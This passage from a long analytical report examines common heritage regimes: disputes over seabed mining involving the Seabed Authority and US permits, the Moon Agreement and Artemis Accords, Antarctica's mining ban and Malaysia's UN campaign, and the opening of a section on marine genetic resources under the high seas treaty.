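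At the end of May, NORI and TOML asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to clarify the procedures behind the inquiry or give the companies information about them, and told both sides to cooperate and avoid aggravating the dispute. The inquiry continued, but the Council gave the expert commission until the middle of 2027 to provide the information.

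On 20 July, two days after the order, the Council considered whether to extend NORI's fifteen-year exploration contract, which was due to end. It approved the extension, along with those of a German and a Chinese contractor. Brazil said the approval was not a judgment on whether contractors had complied, and several European governments reserved the right to act on the inquiry's findings. Costa Rica and Chile wanted a contractor's record to count in such decisions. Greenpeace warned that companies could take a lack of consequences as permission.

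The Council had a reasonable case for caution, because NORI could have complained of being punished without a finding if the Council had refused the extension before finishing the inquiry. The result is still awkward, since NORI keeps its exclusive rights under the Authority while its parent pursues a rival permit.

The Secretary-General also drafted a request for an advisory opinion from the Chamber, with three questions:

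- whether the ban on appropriating the Area is customary law;
- what members must do to avoid recognising claims over the Area or its resources;
- what they must do to avoid recognising rights in minerals that someone has already recovered.

The Secretary-General's draft left out the hardest question, which is whether a state outside the Convention breaks international law by acting alone in the Area. The United States already disclaims sovereignty over the deep seabed, so it could accept a favourable answer to the draft's first question and go on issuing permits. China proposed asking the harder question directly, which would be more useful but riskier, because the Chamber might say no. The draft's other two questions concern members' duties, and the answers could affect anyone who buys the metal.

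The Assembly did not agree to send the request. Many governments supported the idea but wanted more time and control over the wording, and the United Kingdom asked what needed clarifying. Malta, which started the diplomatic process in 1967, is now coordinating work on the questions before the Assembly meets again in July 2027.

### The case for the American permits

NOAA's final rule describes two parallel systems, in which the Authority regulates mining by countries that joined the Convention and NOAA regulates mining by Americans. On this view, the United States takes nothing from the Authority, because it never gave the Authority power over its citizens. The 1980 Act also states that the United States needs a supply of these minerals that does not depend on other governments' export policies.

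American representatives told the Council in July 2026 that their rules set strong environmental and transparency standards and that they welcomed comments from other countries. They also said they had so far only announced that they had received applications. That was incomplete, because NOAA had certified USA-B two months earlier, though it had not issued a licence.

The company's best argument is the Council's delay. Its subsidiaries have explored for more than a decade, Nauru followed the treaty's procedure for setting a deadline, and the Council missed it. The company also says that the environmental evidence is better than critics claim. Hupp reports that it cites modelling in which most of the disturbed sediment settles within ten metres of the collector's tracks, and says its data have supported 46 peer-reviewed studies. But that modelling cannot show how long the animals in the tracks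 would take to recover.

### The case against them

The two-year rule weakens the complaint about delay. NORI could have applied to the Authority at any time after July 2023 and forced the Council to decide. It might have lost, or waited years for a result, but the treaty gave it a remedy it did not use.

It would also be unfair for the parent of NORI and TOML to mine their reserved sites under American law. The company would have reached the seabed through a privilege meant for poor countries, then left the system that was supposed to pay those countries. Nauru and Tonga might still receive money under their private agreements, but countries without such agreements, such as Chad and Bolivia, would get nothing.

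American applications also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed reserved for the Enterprise, an area almost the size of Austria. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim head, told the Council that Pardo would be "turning in" his grave if those areas were compromised.

Some people who commented on NOAA's rule questioned the argument from national supply, saying that the real problem is foreign control of processing rather than mining. The company's plans partly support them. It is considering a plant in Japan, run by the processor PAMCO, in case its proposed Texas facility is not ready, and it says the Texas investment depends on American government support. Japan is a friendlier supplier than China, but the United States would still have to import the processed metal.

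Opponents worry most that other governments would follow the United States. If it can license the Area alone, a state that leaves the Convention could try the same, and two governments might license the same site. Delegates in July spoke of overlapping claims and competition to offer the weakest environmental rules. This is plausible but not certain, because seabed mining is expensive and risky, and the two rival systems that emerged in the 1980s did not lead to any mines.

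### What buyers, insurers and partner states risk

A buyer in a member state could pay for metal that the state's courts do not recognise as the seller's property. Metal is hard to trace once a smelter has mixed it with other supplies, so the practical danger depends on whether member states act, for example by banning imports or requiring proof of origin. Some customers may refuse to buy the metal regardless. In 2021 BMW, Volvo, Google and Samsung SDI said they would not buy deep-sea minerals until the risks were better understood.

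Insurance may also depend on whether the mining is lawful. English law, which governs much of the world's marine insurance, implies a promise in each policy that the voyage is lawful. Britain is a member of the Authority, and if an English court decided that mining without a contract from the Authority was unlawful, the insurer might not have to pay. The shipowner would find this out only after an accident. No court has ruled on this. Lenders would probably want a ruling before lending, because a ship without reliable insurance is poor security for a loan.

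Japan is the partner state with the most immediate problem. According to Hupp, the Japanese government plans to finance up to half the changes that PAMCO's plant would need. Japan is a party to the Convention, so if the plant processed nodules mined under an American permit, another party could challenge Japan before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Japanese organisations also hold exploration contracts from the Authority, which protect them only as long as other states respect the Authority's decisions.

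Switzerland could face similar questions about Allseas, which is based there and is planning the offshore operation with The Metals Company. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition has urged members to act against their own companies without waiting for an advisory opinion. It has also suggested asking the Chamber whether the Authority could blacklist companies involved in unlawful mining.

Nauru and Tonga risk losing their contractors' rights if the inquiry finds a serious breach. In July the Council urged sponsoring states to report non-compliance and what they had done about it. For Nauru, a full report might mean giving evidence against a company whose American permit could earn it far more than its payments for nodules.

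The Metals Company has less time than most of the governments involved. In November 2026 it reported $123 million in available funds, which it expected to last at least a year. It and Allseas had cut the estimated cost of reaching first production from $800 million to $300 million by planning to start with one million tons a year, a third of the output in the MIT model. A permit makes that money easier to raise, but lenders still cannot be sure that a smelter in Japan will be free to accept the nodules.

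## The Moon Agreement: common heritage with few parties

The United States licenses seabed mining without claiming the seabed, and it holds that it can do the same on the Moon, where it meets less resistance. The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but it has only 17 parties, and none of them has landed a spacecraft of its own on the Moon.

### What the Outer Space Treaty left open

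The Moon Agreement builds on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article I of that treaty requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" and calls this activity the province of all mankind. Article II forbids national appropriation of any part of space by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), published by the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where states negotiate space law.

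The phrase "province of all mankind" came from the Soviet draft. *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?* (Bird, 2025) describes the 1966 debate over it. Egypt's delegate wanted the phrase in the body of the treaty because he feared it would become purely theoretical in the preamble. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, linked the provision to publishing discoveries and giving other countries access. Bird concludes that the negotiators mainly expected to share information and research. A French delegate asked whether "use" could include extracting minerals from the Moon, though he found the idea hard to imagine, but the treaty does not mention mining.

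Suppose a company digs ice from a crater near the Moon's south pole and sells it to make rocket fuel. Deplano (2023), in *Inclusive Space Law*, finds three scholarly views of what Article I would require. Under the narrowest view, the company's government need only avoid harming other countries. Under the second, the activity must benefit every country at once, however little each gains, so publishing the survey data might be enough. Under the third, the activity must provide a benefit that poorer countries can use.

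States also disagree about whether selling the ice would breach Article II. The United States says that a company can own what it extracts without anyone appropriating the Moon. According to Bird, Russia argues that lunar material remains part of outer space after extraction, so nobody can own it.

### What Article 11 added

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. The Agreement also covers the other bodies in the solar system except Earth. Nobody may own the Moon's surface, its subsurface or its "natural resources in place", but the words "in place" mean that this ban does not cover ice a company has already extracted. Unlike the seabed regime, the Agreement sets no conditions for selling recovered minerals.

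Under Article 11(5), the parties undertake to set up an international regime for the Moon's resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible". One of the regime's main purposes must be equitable sharing, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed directly or indirectly to exploring the Moon. The Law of the Sea Convention's provisions on sharing give no such credit to explorers. A developing country and a government that had spent billions on lunar missions could therefore both ask for a larger share, and the Agreement does not explain how to weigh their claims.

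The Agreement has no equivalent of the Seabed Authority, no royalty and no voting rules for the future regime. It also gives nobody the power to decide when mining is about to become feasible. Pardo had also wanted the seabed treaty to postpone the details, but he wanted it to leave them to a body that could write them later.

The most disputed question is whether companies may mine before the regime exists. *The Moon Agreement*, a commentary from McGill University's Institute of Air and Space Law, notes that Article 11(5) can be read as requiring the regime first. American negotiators denied that the Agreement imposed a moratorium. They had a good textual argument, since the 1969 seabed resolution had already set out an explicit moratorium and Article 11 contains nothing like it. Article 6 also lets parties use lunar materials to support their missions during scientific research. Still,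 a bank would have had reason to worry about lending to a mine when governments had promised to write the rules later.

### Argentina, Moscow and Washington

Argentina was the earliest and most persistent supporter of common heritage in space. Its delegate Aldo Armando Cocca used the idea at the UN in 1967, some months before Pardo's speech. COPUOS began considering a Moon treaty in 1969 on the initiative of Argentina, Poland and France, and in 1970 Argentina proposed a text that applied common heritage to the Moon's resources. According to Bird, Argentina argued that this required no new law, because the Outer Space Treaty had already put the Moon beyond anyone's ownership. Iran submitted only one clause, which recognised the Moon as a common heritage.

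The Soviet Union circulated its own draft in May 1971 without the phrase "common heritage of mankind". In a 1973 paper it argued that "the province of all mankind" was already settled law, and that this phrase meant all states could use the Moon but could not jointly own it. That position was hard to reconcile with a heritage belonging to everyone. The United States was more receptive to common heritage in the early 1970s, as Nixon had been regarding the seabed.

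Neither superpower seems to have thought the treaty urgent. The McGill commentary quotes a September 1971 memorandum from the US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Written after a meeting with Soviet officials, the memorandum called the Soviet draft redundant in many respects and "proposed largely as a time consumer", and said that the United States would support it. The commentary suggests that the two governments wanted to keep COPUOS too busy to interfere with their space programmes. The memorandum shows that at least some American officials saw no practical need for the treaty, but a single document from an intelligence agency cannot establish what either government intended over the next eight years.

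The talks remained stuck until 1979. Deplano, citing the space lawyer Bin Cheng, attributes the breakthrough to intense informal consultations on Article 11. Developing countries got the words "common heritage", and the spacefaring states got the regime postponed to a later treaty. Article 11 also specifies that the common heritage "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", which made it harder to argue that the seabed rules then under negotiation applied to the Moon too. The General Assembly adopted the Agreement without a vote that December.

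### The campaign in the United States

The best-organised opposition came from the L5 Society, a group of American space enthusiasts who wanted to build the large orbiting colonies designed by the physicist Gerard O'Neill. They named the group after a point where the gravity of the Earth and Moon would help keep a colony in position. Launching the building materials from Earth would have cost far too much, so O'Neill planned to mine them on the Moon. The Moon Agreement threatened this project by discouraging lunar mining.

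The society hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had negotiated for the United States at the Law of the Sea conference. He and other critics could point to the draft seabed treaty, with its Enterprise, technology transfer and limits on output, as a preview of the lunar regime. The aerospace company United Technologies also opposed the Agreement. Its president, Alexander Haig, later became Reagan's first Secretary of State.

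American officials replied that the words "in place" allowed companies to own what they extracted, and that the United States could refuse to join any later regime it disliked. These arguments did not persuade the Senate, which held hearings in 1980. Neither President Carter nor his successors signed the Agreement.

The L5 Society's members have often taken credit for this result, but their task was probably easier than it sounds, because the two senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, had already objected to the Agreement in late 1979. The campaign also does not explain why the Soviet Union, where no such group could lobby, stayed out.

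### Who joined and who left

The Agreement needed only five ratifications and took effect in July 1984. The United Nations' official record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists 17 parties: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* adds Colombia, apparently by mistake. The declaration printed with Colombia's entry, which claims part of the orbit used by communications satellites, seems to belong to the Outer Space Treaty, because the UK government's records for that treaty include France's objection to Colombia's interpretation.

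The United States, Russia, China and Japan have never signed the Moon Agreement. Neither has Argentina, which did much to bring it about. India and France signed in the early 1980s but did not ratify.

Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012 and gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023, effective a year later, without giving a reason. It was the first state to withdraw from any of the five UN space treaties. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* argues that it wanted to be free to pass its own law on space resources and to compete with the United Arab Emirates, which already had one. Listner infers these motives from circumstances, but they are consistent with Saudi Arabia's statement to COPUOS in April 2026 that it had drafted regulations that would cover the extraction and use of space resources.

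Listner thought that Australia and Mexico might follow, but both are still parties.

### Mining laws and the Artemis Accords

In November 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own, use and sell resources they obtain in space. Like the 1980 Act on seabed mining, the law disclaims sovereignty. Unlike that Act, it doesn't support common heritage or tax miners to pay for a future treaty. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Foreign companies can use Luxembourg's law by setting up a subsidiary there. A Canadian mining firm similarly gained access to the seabed through Nauru and Tonga.

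President Trump formally rejected the Moon Agreement in an April 2020 executive order. Listner explains that American silence might otherwise have helped supporters argue that the Agreement's principles were becoming customary law.

That October the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, named after the American programme to return astronauts to the Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) describes ten principles, including transparency, emergency assistance and the release of scientific data. The Accords cover only governments' civil space activities, so a company's claim to own the ice it extracts still depends on national law. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", a clause quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the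 Moon Treaty*. They also promise to help develop international rules in COPUOS, though the Accords do not require them to wait for those rules before mining.

Membership of the Artemis Accords has grown quickly, from 70 signatories in July 2026 to 78 when Vietnam signed on 28 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords |
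|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1967 | 1979 | 2020 |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Political commitment |
| States taking part | 116 (January 2025) | 17 | 78 (October 2026) |
| Mining | Not mentioned | Parties must set up a regime once it is about to become feasible | Not inherently appropriation |
| What states share | Undefined benefits | Benefits from the resources | Scientific data |

Bird takes the Accords' membership as evidence that states are rejecting common heritage for the Moon. This evidence is less clear than Bird suggests, because signing a political statement is much easier than ratifying a treaty. At least ten of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties have also signed the Accords, including Australia, Chile and Morocco, and Australia says it sees no conflict between the two. Belgium criticised such arrangements at the UN in 2023 as a "club based model" but signed the Accords in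 January 2024, and Malta, which proposed common heritage for the seabed in 1967, signed in 2026.

China and Russia are planning a separate lunar station with partner countries. SpacePolicyOnline counts 13 countries in the project, three of which have also signed the Accords, and notes that the details of its principles are not public.

### The working group's two lists

A COPUOS working group is trying to write principles for space resources by 2027. In July 2025, its chair, Steven Freeland of Australia, and vice-chair, Ayman Mahmoud Mohamed Ahmed of Egypt, produced the *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. Part 1 covers subjects on which delegations broadly agreed, such as peaceful use, safety and international responsibility. Part 2 contains provisions on which they did not agree.

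Most of the provisions with money or control at stake are in Part 2:

- **Extraction.** One clause repeats the Accords almost word for word on whether mining is appropriation.
- **Safety zones.** A state could declare a temporary zone around its mining site to prevent interference. Good sites for ice may be scarce, so a long-lasting zone could come close to a territorial claim.
- **Benefits.** States could later develop rules for "equitable sharing" of the benefits, and could share a portion of the extracted resources with other states and scientists.
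- **Licensing.** States could later develop an international mechanism to license or coordinate mining.

Even the disputed text on benefits would only allow a future revision of the principles to address the subject, and the principles would not be binding.

The United States still objected in April 2026, when its delegation told COPUOS's legal subcommittee that discussing how to share resources nobody had yet extracted on a large scale was "counterproductive", according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The delegation said companies first had to survey the Moon and test their equipment. In another United Nations transcript from the session, a speaker describing NASA's lunar plans said that space needs no further binding agreements. Italy took a middle position and asked for benefit sharing that was practical and widely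 acceptable. Iran (2026) wanted an eventual binding framework.

The Group of 77 (G-77 and China, 2026) expressed concern about national mining laws and asked that developing countries not be excluded from the benefits. It called space "the common province of humankind". It did not ask for a common heritage regime in its statement on space resources, and those words do not appear in Freeland and Ahmed's draft either.

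According to another United Nations transcript, Freeland told the subcommittee that a consolidated draft would follow by early September 2026, with up to six more meetings before the next annual session.

The American argument about timing has some merit, since the seabed negotiators wrote rules on output for mines that never opened. But if states wait until companies are selling lunar ice, those companies and their governments will have investments to defend. The draft's clause on benefits fixes no quantities, so it carries little of the risk that made the 1982 seabed terms so damaging.

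### Whether the phrase drove states away

Many writers blame the words "common heritage" for the Moon Agreement's failure. The simplest evidence is that the Outer Space Treaty, which doesn't use those words, has almost seven times as many parties. But the two treaties also offered governments different things. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, both of which governments wanted immediately, while the Moon Agreement mostly offered a promise to negotiate later.

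Deplano takes developing countries' failure to ratify the Moon Agreement as a sign that they did not support its underlying principles. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that most of them joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which also contains the phrase "common heritage of mankind". The Convention gave coastal states a 200-mile zone with fish and oil in it, whereas the Moon Agreement offered a share of something nobody was producing. A lack of practical benefit also explains Argentina's absence better than dislike of a principle it had proposed.

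The history of exploration supports this explanation. After a Soviet probe returned from the Moon in August 1976, no country made another soft landing there until China did in December 2013. In 1994, ten years after the Agreement took effect, the General Assembly had to consider whether to review it. There was still no mining to regulate, and the Assembly took no action.

The wording seems to have mattered most in the United States around 1980. The American government had been comfortable with the phrase "common heritage" when it had little specific meaning. By the end of the 1970s, the Group of 77 had attached many specific demands to it in the seabed talks, so opponents could attack the Moon Agreement for terms it did not contain.

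Lack of need cannot explain why so few states have joined the Moon Agreement since 2015, because governments now take lunar mining seriously and no other treaty promised a regime for it. Only Venezuela and Armenia have joined in that time, Saudi Arabia has left, and states interested in mining have written their own laws. Avoiding the phrase "common heritage" has not brought delegates in the working group to agreement on benefit sharing. For the countries most likely to mine, the main obstacle now seems to be the prospect of having to share more than scientific data with other countries, whatever the duty is called.

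## Antarctica: common heritage against a group already in charge

Nobody governed the Moon when states negotiated the Moon Agreement, but twelve countries had been running Antarctica under their own treaty since 1961. When Malaysia began a campaign at the United Nations in 1982 to make the continent a common heritage, it was asking these countries to share control they already had.

### The treaty and the seven claims

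In the first half of the twentieth century, Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica. Hayashi (1986), in *The Antarctica Question in the United Nations*, puts the claimed area at about 85 per cent of the continent. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims partly overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but said they had grounds to make them. India asked the General Assembly to discuss Antarctica in 1956 and 1958 but withdrew both requests.

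The seven claimants and five other countries cooperated on polar research during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 and signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. The treaty (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1961) covers everything south of 60 degrees south. It bans military activity and nuclear explosions, protects freedom of research and lets the governing states inspect one another's stations.

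Article IV put the dispute over territory on hold. No party gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new one or enlarge an old one. If Britain builds a research station on land that Argentina also claims, for example, Britain's claim is no stronger than before. This arrangement is weaker than the ban on appropriating the seabed, because the claims still exist.

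Any member of the United Nations may join the Antarctic Treaty, but only the "consultative parties" make decisions. These are the twelve original signatories and any country that joined later and conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. A measure takes effect only when all the consultative parties entitled to consider it have approved it. The preamble refers to "the interest of all mankind", but the treaty does not mention minerals or give other countries a share of anything.

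### Malaysia's case and the replies

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, spoke to the General Assembly on 29 September 1982, five months after the law of the sea conference adopted its Convention. He said that Antarctica had no native population and so belonged to the international community. He argued that the United Nations should administer it, or that "the present occupants" should act as trustees for all nations, much as Pardo had wanted a trustee for the seabed.

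The treaty states had begun privately negotiating rules for Antarctic mining that June. Malaysia won support for a UN study from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda then asked the UN General Assembly to put the "Question of Antarctica" on its agenda. The first debate opened on 28 November 1983 and is recorded in the Assembly's *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983).

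Malaysia's delegate, Zainal Abidin, said that few countries could afford a polar research programme, so joining the treaty would oblige them to follow rules they had no part in making. He called this "accession without representation". He cited an estimate of 45 billion barrels of oil off western Antarctica alone, and found it suspicious that governments were writing mining rules in closed meetings when they thought mining impractical before the next century. He proposed the same elements Malta had wanted for the seabed, including non-appropriation, international management and benefit sharing. Antigua's delegate objected to the secrecy of the treaty meetings and, because of apartheid, to the presence of South Africa, an original member.

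Australia replied for the consultative parties that replacing the treaty could lead to an arms race and new territorial claims, and that it was unrealistic to expect governments to agree on anything better. Chile argued that the seabed and outer space had been legal voids, whereas Antarctica already had laws and claimants. Britain later added that the group's decisions nearly always restricted its own members' freedom, so they did not disadvantage anyone outside it.

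Britain's argument works for rules that protect seals, but not for mining rules, which would decide who could take oil and so deprive everyone else of it. Chile's is only partly convincing, because even some treaty members, including the United States, did not recognise the territorial claims. If those claims were invalid, the seabed off Antarctica might belong to no coastal state, and Pakistan and the Philippines suggested that the Seabed Authority's jurisdiction could extend there. Australia's argument was the strongest in practice, because the consultative parties had the stations and ships, and amending the treaty required the consent of all of them.

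Australia also said that common heritage had a developmental purpose that did not suit Antarctica's fragile environment. The seabed regime did have that purpose, since governments had designed it around mining.

### Votes without the treaty states

In December 1983 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on Antarctica, without a vote, asking the Secretary-General for a study. The study appeared in 1984 and both sides praised it. Malaysia then wanted a special committee to examine it, but could not get the Non-Aligned Movement to agree, mainly because India and Argentina resisted. Argentina claimed territory in Antarctica. India had twice tried to raise Antarctica at the United Nations in the 1950s, but had joined the treaty and become a consultative party in 1983.

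The consensus broke down in 1985. The New Zealand newspaper report *Vote declined* describes how Australia withdrew the treaty group's own draft resolution and the group announced that it would not vote. That December one of Malaysia's resolutions passed by 96 votes to none, with 11 abstentions and 52 countries not voting, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of Antarctica* (1985). China, by then a consultative party, abstained. Peru, which belonged to the treaty but had no vote in its decisions, supported Malaysia.

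The treaty states kept up this tactic for years. In 1987 the Assembly voted by 100 to none, with 10 abstentions, to ask them to invite the UN Secretary-General to all their meetings, including the minerals talks (*No consensus on Antarctica*). The UN General Assembly's *Question of Antarctica* (1991) records 94 votes in favour, none against, 7 abstentions and 65 countries not voting. The United Nations had grown from 159 members to 166 since the 1985 vote, but the number of countries voting with Malaysia had not grown.

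By not voting, the treaty states avoided both losing and suggesting that the Assembly could decide the matter. This also made the results look more one-sided than they were, since the countries not voting included nearly all those whose consent any new regime would need.

Calls to exclude South Africa attracted more support, with 122 votes in 1987. The UN General Assembly's *Question of Antarctica* (1989) shows how treaty membership divided developing countries. At a committee meeting that November, Argentina, Brazil and India voted to exclude South Africa, then declined to take part in the vote on Malaysia's wider resolution. They agreed with other developing countries about apartheid, but as consultative parties they had a privileged position in Antarctica to protect.

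### From a minerals convention to a mining ban

The treaty states finished their minerals convention in Wellington on 2 June 1988. It would have banned mining unless a commission agreed by consensus to open an area. A smaller committee, including any state that claimed the area, would then have dealt with applications. The convention had no equivalent of the Seabed Authority's duty to share revenue with all countries. Nineteen states signed it, but none ratified it.

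Opposition within the treaty group stopped the convention after the UN resolutions had failed to. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel. Two months later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. Greenpeace was already running a base in Antarctica to promote a "world park", and the French ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau was campaigning against the convention. In May Australia announced it would not sign. France also turned against the convention, and the two governments proposed a wilderness reserve instead. The convention could not take effect without all the claimant states, so either country could block it alone.

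The consultative parties adopted the Madrid Protocol on environmental protection in October 1991. It makes Antarctica a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and bans all mineral activities except scientific research. It took effect in 1998 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2013).

The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. Until then, the consultative parties can lift it only unanimously. From 2048, any one of them can call a review conference, where changes will not need unanimous support. Even then, the ban must stay until binding rules on mining are in force.

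A mining ban avoids most of the problems that have delayed benefit sharing on the seabed. Nobody has to choose between population and income as the basis for each country's share, or guess what a mine will earn. Bolivia and Chad benefit from an undamaged Antarctica without needing to send ships or scientists there or have a seat at the meetings. But they receive no money, so the ban does nothing to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, the aim that had made common heritage attractive to the Group of 77.

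The treaty states could also ban mining easily, because no company had a mine in Antarctica. They have had more trouble protecting krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, because countries already fish for them. A separate 1980 convention set up a commission to manage marine life in the Southern Ocean, and the commission also decides by consensus. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that several governments complained at the 2025 treaty meeting that China and Russia had blocked the renewal of a conservation measure, which led to the region's largest krill catch in decades.

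### How much Malaysia caused

The order of events suggests that Malaysia followed Australia and France in supporting a mining ban. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly still wanted a minerals regime, provided that all countries could help negotiate it, according to its *Question of Antarctica* (1988). Malaysia and its allies did not urge support for a ban on prospecting and mining until a draft resolution of November 1989, six months after Australia's announcement. Zainal Abidin had mentioned the world park idea in 1983, but as a proposal from environmentalists.

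The campaign probably still helped the environmentalists. It publicised negotiations that might otherwise have received little attention, and gave the treaty states a reason to show that they were not acting only for themselves. This effect is hard to measure, but the Australian and French refusals would have stopped the convention even if Malaysia had never raised the subject. Australia may also have refused because the convention would have given other countries a say over mining in the two-fifths of the continent that it claims.

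Malaysia's influence on openness is easier to see. The group grew from 14 consultative parties early in 1983 to 18 by the end of 1985, with Brazil and India joining shortly before the first UN debate. Admitting them helped the treaty states answer the charge that they were a rich countries' club. But India had also sent its own expeditions, so its admission was not due only to Malaysia.

Treaty members without a vote gained the right to observe meetings, including the minerals talks. Hayashi, a diplomat from Japan, a founding member of the treaty, thought many of the early criticisms rested on misunderstandings, but he recommended sending meeting reports to the United Nations, admitting more observers and considering a small secretariat. In *Question of Antarctica* (1994), the UN General Assembly welcomed the consultative parties' delivery of their latest report. The secretariat opened in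 Buenos Aires in 2004.

### Malaysia joins

The UN debate became less confrontational after the mining ban and the end of apartheid. The Assembly returned to deciding by consensus and discussed Antarctica less often. In 2005 it stopped scheduling debates on the subject, although it formally kept an interest in it.

Malaysia had meanwhile begun working with the treaty states. Mahathir, who had started the campaign, eventually recommended that Malaysia join them, according to *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*. Malaysia joined in 2011 but has not become a consultative party. It can speak at meetings but cannot vote, an arrangement its delegate had attacked in 1983.

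Excluded countries therefore won much better access to information and a route to membership, but not common ownership or a general right to decide. The treaty now has 58 parties, 29 of them consultative (Ferrada, 2026, *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*). The consultative parties, the "privileged few" of Malaysia's complaint, had 55 per cent of the world's people according to a 2021 calculation in the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*, but they are still only about 15 per cent of the UN's member states.

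The Antarctic Treaty's meetings are also only partly open. In June 2026 the treaty's secretariat published the minutes of that year's meeting in less than a month, possibly a record, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pressed for more transparency. But critics have long objected that the negotiations themselves are closed (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*).

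Gaining a vote has become harder because each consultative party can block a newcomer. At the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied and failed. Russia questioned whether Canada did enough research, since Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure and no fully developed national programme. Ferrada argues that politics also matters, because governments have linked Canada's application to that of Belarus. Belarus supports Russia's war against Ukraine, which is a consultative party. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs encourages all three applicants to keep trying. The consultative parties will probably consider the three applications again in South Korea in May 2027, along with one from Colombia.

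## Marine genetic resources: sharing gains from information that can be copied

The ban on Antarctic mining is fairly easy to police because nobody could run a mine there in secret, but genes are much harder to control. A biologist can bring home a deep-sea microbe in a test tube, and once a laboratory publishes its DNA sequence, anyone can copy it online. In June 2023 governments adopted the BBNJ Agreement, commonly known as the high seas treaty. It deals with marine life beyond national jurisdiction, including who should gain from such discoveries.

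The treaty applies to the deep seabed and the water above it. It defines marine genetic resources as material from marine organisms that contains "functional units of heredity", essentially genes, of actual or potential value.

### From a hot spring to a detergent

Suppose a university sends a robot submarine to scrape a few grams of material off a hydrothermal vent, a type of hot spring, on the floor of the Atlantic. Researchers extract DNA from the microbes in the sample and sequence it, recording the genes as long strings of letters. They publish a paper and upload the sequences to a public database. The largest databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, share their records with one another and let anyone download them for free. Negotiators call such records digital sequence information, although the high seas treaty never defines the term.

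Years later, a detergent company searches the database for enzymes that work in hot water. It finds a promising gene, orders a synthetic copy, puts the copy into a bacterium that is easy to grow, and alters the gene until the enzyme cleans better. It then patents the altered enzyme and sells it. Nobody at the company has touched the original sample, and the altered gene may no longer match any gene found in the ocean.

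Few samples reach this stage. *Unlocking the global commons* (Rometius and Wang, 2025) warns that many marine genetic resources may never earn much, because their value depends on long and uncertain research. It also notes that developed countries hold most of the patents. Robert Blasiak and colleagues reported in 2018 that the German company BASF had registered 47 per cent of all marine gene sequences in patents, though their count included organisms from coastal waters.

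Unlike a nodule, a gene sequence is just as useful to everyone else after one company has used it, and a few grams of material from a hydrothermal vent may be enough that no one ever needs to collect more. Chalakkal and Simi conclude in *Marine biodiversity management from the global commons* that the value of genetic resources lies in the information they hold, not in the material itself.

Genetic information can be copied, which makes sharing easier in one way but removes the main source of leverage in the seabed regime. A mining company needs an exclusive site, which it can get from the Seabed Authority, and its ship is visible for months. A detergent company that uses marine genetic information needs no site and gets its exclusive rights from a national patent office. AI models can also be copied at almost no cost, but a company can keep a model private, unlike the information in a public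 database.

### Two principles in one treaty

The Law of the Sea Convention does not mention marine genetic resources. Scientists first saw animals living around deep-sea vents in 1977, when the seabed talks were well under way and delegates were thinking about metals. Article 136 covers the Area's resources, but Article 133 defines them as minerals.

According to Rometius and Wang, the United States and Japan argued that genetic resources fall under the freedom of the high seas, so whoever collects them first may use them. Russia took the same side. At the first negotiating session, the United States said that a sharing regime would "stifle or impede exploration, science, innovation, and entrepreneurship" (quoted in Goonesekere 2023, *International Treaty Negotiations*). The Group of 77 wanted common heritage to cover genetic resources everywhere beyond national jurisdiction.

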